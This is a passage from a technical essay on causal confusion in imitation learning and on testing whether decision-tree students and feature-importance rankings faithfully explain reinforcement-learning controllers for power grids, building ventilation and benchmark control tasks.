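A student that copies recorded actions is especially likely to use such traces. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the light never triggers braking in the first place. A network that cannot see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

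The mistake does not show up in held-out recordings, because the light and the brake coincide there too. The researchers tested this on several control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. They compared these policies with others that received random noise instead or, in video games, the original images. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data. The policies without the previous action approached the expert's rewards as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In the game Pong, the policies that saw the previous action had lower validation loss but earned lower rewards.

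De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by other researchers that had the same pattern without an artificial extra input. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it needed an average of 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30. It also had more collisions, 6.49 compared with 3.38, although these averages varied widely.

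The later paper *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a narrower problem, policies that copy the previous action, which it calls the *copycat problem*. It criticises the earlier experiments for adding the misleading input to simplified tasks, and proposes a method intended to be more practical, which needs no access to the environment during training.

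Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use control over a system's starting state to decide which observations to hide from the student. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an observation that influences the expert. They demonstrate the method on two small systems, a robot arm and a cart that balances a pole.

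### Could bus assignments play this role on the grid?

Bus assignments partly reflect the controller's earlier switching, so the students in the grid study might have used them the way the driving network used the brake light. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not test this hypothesis.

Element 8, which the tree tests first, does not fit the simplest version. If it belongs to substation 1, where the simulator's topology vector would place it, neither of the teacher's two most frequent actions would move it. But a tree cannot split its data on a reading that never changes, so something must have changed this one, perhaps one of the teacher's rarer actions. If the element is the end of a power line, a disconnection could also have changed the reading, and the test would then detect an outage rather than a past action.

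If the elements are numbered differently, element 8 could belong to substation 8, and the test might show whether the teacher had already taken action 147. Anyone with the code could find out by looking up element 8 and logging its bus number before and after each action.

The teacher's preference for action 147 allows another version of the hypothesis. Repeating a completed switch has no effect, so a policy that keeps choosing this action is in effect holding the current configuration. A student could imitate much of this behaviour by recognising the configuration and repeating the switch that produced it, which would require the topology vector but not the line loadings.

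The closed-loop results show no sign of harmful causal confusion. Causal confusion typically combines low imitation error with poor performance, but these students imitated the teacher imperfectly and kept the grid running longer. Unlike a brake light, bus assignments help determine the current in every line, so a good policy may have sound reasons to use them. A high importance score for the waiting time before a substation can be switched again would support the hypothesis better than a high score for topology does, because waiting times reflect recent actions more clearly.

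### Changing readings within physical limits

In the toy example, the four rules agree on every state in the original record, so sampling more of those states would not distinguish them. The analyst can identify the teacher's rule with two queries, asking what the teacher does on bus 2 with low loading and on bus 1 with high loading. The answers are "hold" and "switch", which only the rule that uses the loading would give.

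de Haan and colleagues use a similar idea to choose their queries. They train one network to imitate the expert with randomly chosen observations hidden, and tell the network which ones are missing. This produces many candidate policies, one for each set of visible observations. The researchers then look for states in which the candidates' action probabilities differ most and ask the expert what to do there. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer queries than DAgger. A human expert's time is scarce, but a PPO teacher can answer as many queries as an analyst likes.

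On a power grid, the queries should be states that can occur. The analyst could fix the topology in the simulator and vary consumer demand, so that the line loadings change while the bus assignments stay the same. If PPO's most probable action changed often across these states and the tree's action rarely did, the two policies would respond differently to realistic changes in electrical conditions. The permutation rankings suggest this result but cannot establish it, because shuffling also produces impossible states.

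The opposite test, in which the analyst moves an element to the other busbar and keeps demand and generation fixed, is harder to interpret. The simulator recalculates the currents, so bus assignments and loadings change together. If the policy then chooses a different action, it could be responding to either change. The analyst could isolate the cause by giving the policy the new bus number with the old loadings, but those readings would be inconsistent with each other. That test shows how the policy computes its action, while the test with recalculated loadings shows how it would behave on the grid.

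### Removing readings and running the policy

An analyst who suspects that a reading is only a trace of past actions can also remove it from the controller's inputs. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, removed inputs from a PPO controller for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Both a gradient-based ranking of the network's 37 inputs and the trees that imitated the network put carbon dioxide levels first. Stieger kept the nine most important inputs and replaced the others with their averages, which cut the number of sensors needed by over 70 per cent. In the final year of recorded data, the controller still chose the same control strategy 97 per cent of the time. Its temperature settings differed from the originals by about 0.75 °C on average, and by an average of 1.23 °C in the most affected of the four zones.

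Stieger had no access to the environment, so he could neither retrain the controller nor test the reduced version on a building. The 97 per cent figure therefore measures agreement in states that the full controller produced. It doesn't show whether the reduced controller would use more energy or leave people uncomfortable.

Carbon dioxide also plays a role similar to that of the toy student's bus. Stieger says it is important because people raise carbon dioxide levels, so the controller can use it to infer which rooms are occupied. But fresh air lowers those levels, and the controller decides how much to supply. A low reading could mean an empty room or a full room that the controller has just ventilated, and recorded data from one controller may not contain enough examples to tell the two apart.

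To settle a conflict between rankings, Stieger removed inputs and retrained agents where he could. In CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the gradient-based method ranked the cart's position first and the pole's angle last, while decision trees ranked position last. New agents trained without position did about as well as agents with all four readings. Without the angle, PPO agents almost always succeeded, but agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, did not learn the task.

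In LunarLander, where an agent lands a simulated spacecraft, the gradient-based ranking usually worked better than the trees' ranking. When Stieger removed the four readings that the gradient-based method ranked lowest, PPO agents still solved 70 per cent of episodes, but no agent could solve the task without the four that the trees ranked lowest. Over both tasks, a ranking that combined the two methods did best, with 67.8 per cent of episodes solved, compared with 58.2 per cent for the gradient-based ranking and 45.4 per cent for the trees.

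These tests show which readings a new agent needs, but the original agent may have used others. Stieger suggests that the CartPole agent might have learned to stay near the centre of the track, which would explain why its output was sensitive to position. The gradient-based ranking could then be right about that agent even though a new one does not need the position reading.

A controller with many inputs has too many combinations to test one by one. De Haan and colleagues instead run their network with different sets of visible observations and fit a linear model of the return, with one weight per observation. The observation types in the grid study would need only nine weights. But a linear model cannot represent redundancy. In the toy record, a policy needs only one of the two observations, yet the model would give both a positive weight.

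### Agreement can hide a large difference in return

How often a student chooses the teacher's action can be a poor guide to its performance, as it was in the grid study, so running the policy matters. *ReShap* compared students of a DQN policy in LunarLander. A decision tree chose the teacher's action in 78.0 per cent of states and earned 45.6 per cent of the teacher's return. A logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the readings for each action, chose the teacher's action in 73.0 per cent of states but earned 198.4 per cent of the teacher's return.

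The DQN teacher was one of the weaker agents, so copying it more closely was not clearly an advantage. With a PPO teacher, the logistic regression kept 99.1 per cent of the teacher's return and the tree kept 81.8 per cent. A linear regression with the same teacher got −258.1 per cent, because its errors accumulated over an episode until the spacecraft crashed. The students' developers therefore judge a student mainly by its return and use agreement as a secondary check.

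The method is based on SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025. SILVER uses feature importance to draw conclusions about actions. It calculates the Shapley values of each state's features and groups states with similar values. It then finds points on the boundary between two groups, converts them back into states and fits a linear regression to those states. This assumes that states with similar Shapley values lead to the same action.

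Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, argue that the assumption works for two actions but fails for more, because one state may lie close to several groups. They instead label each boundary point with the action that the original policy takes there. In the video game MsPacman, which has nine actions, this gave the students only 36 points to learn from, one for each pair of actions. ReShap trains on all the states that the policy visits instead of the boundary points. This change suggests that importance scores alone don't determine what a policy does.

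### Testing under new conditions

Even a closed-loop test can miss a difference if the test episodes contain the same coincidences as the training data. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* proposes changing the conditions to judge explanations of policies that are otherwise indistinguishable. An explanation is more useful if it predicts which policy will fail when a particular relationship between readings no longer holds.

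Researchers could check a prediction that follows from the grid controllers' rankings. If the tree depends mainly on topology, unusual demand on familiar topologies, which has not yet been tested, should reduce its return more than PPO's. So should starting episodes from topologies that the teacher would never have created, which would also break the link between bus assignments and past actions. PPO should always take its most probable action so that random choices don't affect the comparison. Because the tree starts with an advantage, each policy's loss of return should be measured against its own performance in ordinary episodes.

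If both policies lost about the same amount, the difference in rankings would matter little in practice under those conditions. If PPO lost more, the rankings would have been misleading, perhaps because correlated readings distorted them or because line loadings are the less reliable guide in unfamiliar situations. If the tree lost more, that would support the researchers' concern that its rules generalise poorly, and would give an operator a list of conditions in which to distrust it.
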